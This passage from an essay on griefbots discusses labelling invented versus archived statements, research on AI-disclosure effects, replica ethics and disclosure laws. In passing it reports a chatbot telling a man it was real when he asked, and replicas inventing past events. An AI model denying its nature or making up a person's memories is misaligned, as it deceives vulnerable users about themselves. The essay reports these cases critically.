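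$$\frac{50}{90+50} \approx 36\%.$$

In more than a third of the labels, the company would be vouching for something the archive didn't support. The labels wouldn't be reliable until the replica invented less.

Quotations are easier because ordinary software can copy Marta's message into the reply exactly, with its date and recipient, so the language model can't change it. The system should still label the message only as proof that Marta wrote about rain, because she may have exaggerated.

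The archive needs labels too. If Marta's husband types that he remembers thunder, the system should store the sentence under his name, with the date, and separately from her messages. It should do the same with his account of the ring he nearly lost and with each correction he makes to her tone. If he edits out her temper, her sister should be able to see who did it and restore the original.

These records would also show who approved the replica's words. Marta could have reviewed some answers herself before she died, as people do when they record interviews for a playback service. Her husband's approval is weaker evidence, since he can confirm what happened to the two of them but not what she thought about it.

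### Whether disclosure changes what people believe or feel

Disclosure can strongly affect behaviour. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as skilled human staff. When chatbots identified themselves at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

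Labeling a partner as AI also affects how close people feel to it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness* (2026), Tobias Kleinert and colleagues had 492 people exchange written personal questions and answers with a partner. In emotional conversations, people who thought they were talking to a human felt closer to an AI partner than to a real human one. Those who knew their partner was an AI felt less close to it. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but learning that an AI had written the reply reduced the feeling.

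But people can still believe a message after a label tells them an AI wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some people that an AI was the author, told others that a human expert was, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, yet the arguments changed opinions by about the same amount in every group. This may be reasonable, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. The value of a claim about a wedding, however, depends on whether the source knew anything about the wedding.

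In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other misconduct. Even after a specific warning that the video was fake, many viewers, including some who believed the warning, still relied on the confession when they judged the person.

These results suggest that a general notice weakens a user's attachment more than it corrects his beliefs. That would be close to the worst outcome for a griefbot, because Marta's husband would lose some of the comfort and still believe the storm happened. However, none of these experiments involved bereaved people or replicas of anyone the participants had known, and most lasted a single session. They also tested labels on whole messages or speakers rather than on individual statements. A useful study would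 give all mourners the same replica, some with a general notice and others with a label on each statement, and ask them a month later which events had happened. By then they might remember the storm but not its label, since people often forget where a memory came from.

### Principles for people who build replicas

The best-known ethical test for replicas comes from John Danaher and Sven Nyholm. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, set out its five conditions and apply them to Holocaust testimony. Using a replica is permissible if:

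1. the original gave informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
2. it has at least some positive value;
3. people who deal with it know what it is;
4. its makers have taken appropriate steps against harm;
5. the situation doesn't call for the real person to be present.

Danaher and Nyholm intended these conditions to be sufficient together, so a replica that fails one may still be permissible for some other reason. Marta's replica would meet the third condition, transparency, even if it invented her whole marriage, because her husband knows it is a replica. The storm would have to count as a harm under the fourth condition.

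Museums already have replicas of Holocaust survivors that play back recorded answers. Kozlovski and Makhortykh imagine a version that generates new answers in the survivor's voice, with matching video. They think visitors would hardly ever mistake it for a living person, since most of the survivors will have died and the setting will be a museum or a classroom. In their view, transparency here should mean visitors can tell which answers faithfully reflect the testimony and which the software composed.

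Their main example is Eva Kor, whom Nazi doctors experimented on at Auschwitz when she was a child. In 1995 she returned and signed a document that included the words "In my own name, I forgive all Nazis". Other survivors objected to her position. The phrase "in my own name" already serves partly as a label, because it limits her forgiveness to what she could give. A replica that left out the phrase, or that offered a view on forgiveness after the genocide in Rwanda, would make her responsible for a claim she never made.

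Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider having the replica speak about Kor in the third person throughout, but worry that visitors would find it less immersive. They prefer that it say "I" when quoting her and add a disclaimer when it goes beyond her testimony. Their sample disclaimer begins "Although I did not work as a Sonderkommando", referring to the prisoners whom the SS forced to work at the gas chambers. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the disclaimer is a new sentence in Kor's voice. A narrator could give the same information without adding to what she appears to have said.

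They also suggest briefing visitors beforehand and having trained guides discuss the conversation with them afterwards. These are probably better safeguards than any on-screen label, but they aren't available to a widower using such a system at home.

A more recent proposal would let the standard vary with the setting. Hurshman and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers working towards an international consensus, start from harm and proportionality. They add transparency, authenticity, permission to use information, and appropriate access, and let the weight of each value differ between settings such as medicine and entertainment. On this approach, a replica that helps doctors predict Marta's wishes might need a source for every claim, while one that tells her niece bedtime stories might need only a notice.

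### Rules in force

Governments have mostly made rules about disclosing who is speaking. By December 2026, several laws required companies to tell users that a chatbot is an AI.

| Rule | In force since | Notice | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | 5 November 2025 | At the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day | Every three hours of continued use |
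| California's law on companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | If a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human | Every three hours for users known to be minors |
| China's measures on humanlike AI services | 15 July 2026 | For all users | After two hours of continuous use, and at signs of dependence |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Periodic in riskier settings, according to official guidelines |

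The European guidelines do not bind courts. In July the Commission approved the text but planned to adopt it formally only when the translations were ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in more than 20 languages.

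Under these guidelines, one prominent notice is usually enough, but a notice hidden in the terms of service doesn't count. The exceptions are AI companions, because users may become attached to them, and systems that deal with vulnerable people. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it. Big sis Billie would have broken this rule when a man wanted to know whether it was real and it told him it was, although the rule was not yet in force and he lived in New Jersey.

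Article 50's separate rule for deepfakes covers realistic images, audio and video but not text. A company that published a video of Marta would normally have to label it. Her husband would not have to label a video he made for himself, but the company that supplied the software would have to put a machine-readable mark in the file. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June to help companies meet these marking and deepfake labelling duties. The code does not cover the chatbot notice. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the Commission and the EU's AI Board judged the code adequate in July. Generators already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

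Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But these rules only require a company to disclose that an AI is involved, so it could obey them all and still let Marta's replica invent the storm. Consumer law might go further. According to the guidelines, EU law already bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics, which could matter if a company advertised the replica as a store of Marta's real memories.

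China's measures cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) confirms when they took effect. Lawyers disagree slightly about who must receive the two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the steps for users who show signs of dependence, while Just Security describes it as a rule for everyone. Under either reading, a widower who talks to his wife's replica for twenty minutes every evening would rarely see it.

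The same measures ban companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. This appears to rule out offering a fifteen-year-old a griefbot that plays their dead mother, however carefully the company labels it. For adults, an earlier Chinese regulation, 国家互联网信息办公室's *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*, requires a visible mark on AI-generated text or in the chat window around it. That mark, too, identifies who produced the text but doesn't indicate whether the events in it took place.

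In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares a draft of the Chinese measures with the laws of New York and California. According to 辛, the American laws let adults decide what sort of artificial intimacy they want and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, whereas the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their ties to other people. The contrast is real but incomplete, since New York's reminders apply to adults who may not want them.

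### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave. It doesn't allow Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. However, its honesty rules apply to sincere statements, and it doesn't treat role play that a user has set up as lying. If Marta's husband asked Claude to play his wife, Claude could say "I remember our wedding" without breaking those rules.

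This depends heavily on whether he is being sincere, which can change from one sentence to the next. He might ask "Was there really a storm?" as part of the game, or because he has begun to doubt his own memory. Since a wrong guess could leave him with a false memory, the model should treat a question about whether something happened as sincere unless he has clearly indicated otherwise.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told the model not to pretend to be human or to have feelings. It also discouraged the model from reminding people that it is a language model when they only want someone to listen. In June 2025 Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm without a fictional backstory, which could encourage confusion and unhealthy dependence. A general assistant can do without a backstory, but a replica of a person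 needs one.

### A fiction that the user chose

Some people think that labels insult the user. Marta's husband knows that she is dead, and he pays for the replica because it speaks as if she were alive. A theatre doesn't interrupt *Hamlet* to remind the audience that the prince is an actor. On this view, an adult may choose how to console himself, and a company that labels every sentence treats him as if he were confused. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that compulsory reminders could also distress lonely people who already know they are talking to a chatbot, by reminding them that their companion can never be with them.

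Spitale and Germani give this view some support. They compare using a griefbot, when the user understands what it is, to writing letters to the dead, and suggest that this may be acceptable if nobody is harmed. They worry about users who begin to treat the griefbot's answers as having the dead person's authority.

The theatre comparison has a weakness, because the replica mixes real events from the husband's life with invented ones, and he can't tell which are which. The audience at *Hamlet* learns nothing about its own past from the play, and everyone knows that the playwright was free to invent. The husband agreed to pretend that Marta was speaking, but not to be wrong about his own wedding, and he can't consent to a particular invention if he doesn't know that it is one. EU law makes a similar distinction for deepfakes. An evidently fictional work may use a discreet label, but a work that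 also informs people needs the ordinary one.

Other people's interests count as well. If he sends the conversation to Marta's niece, who never chose the fiction, she may mistake the storm for family history. The label should therefore stay attached to the text when he copies or exports it. Marta also had an interest in not having events added to her life, even if her husband enjoys them.

One compromise is to store a label with every sentence but hide it until the user taps the sentence or asks whether something happened. This protects the mood of the conversation and lets the user check a claim before repeating it to the family or relying on it in a decision. But many users would never check, and they would be no better informed than without labels.

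A better design would combine hidden labels with a limit on what the replica may invent. The replica could still tease him about his cooking in Marta's style and guess what she would have thought of a new film, but it could not describe past events that the archive doesn't support. The conversation would suffer in places, because the replica would often have to say that it had no record of something Marta would have known. Some users would prefer that, as Rebecca Nolan did after her father's replica invented a camping trip.
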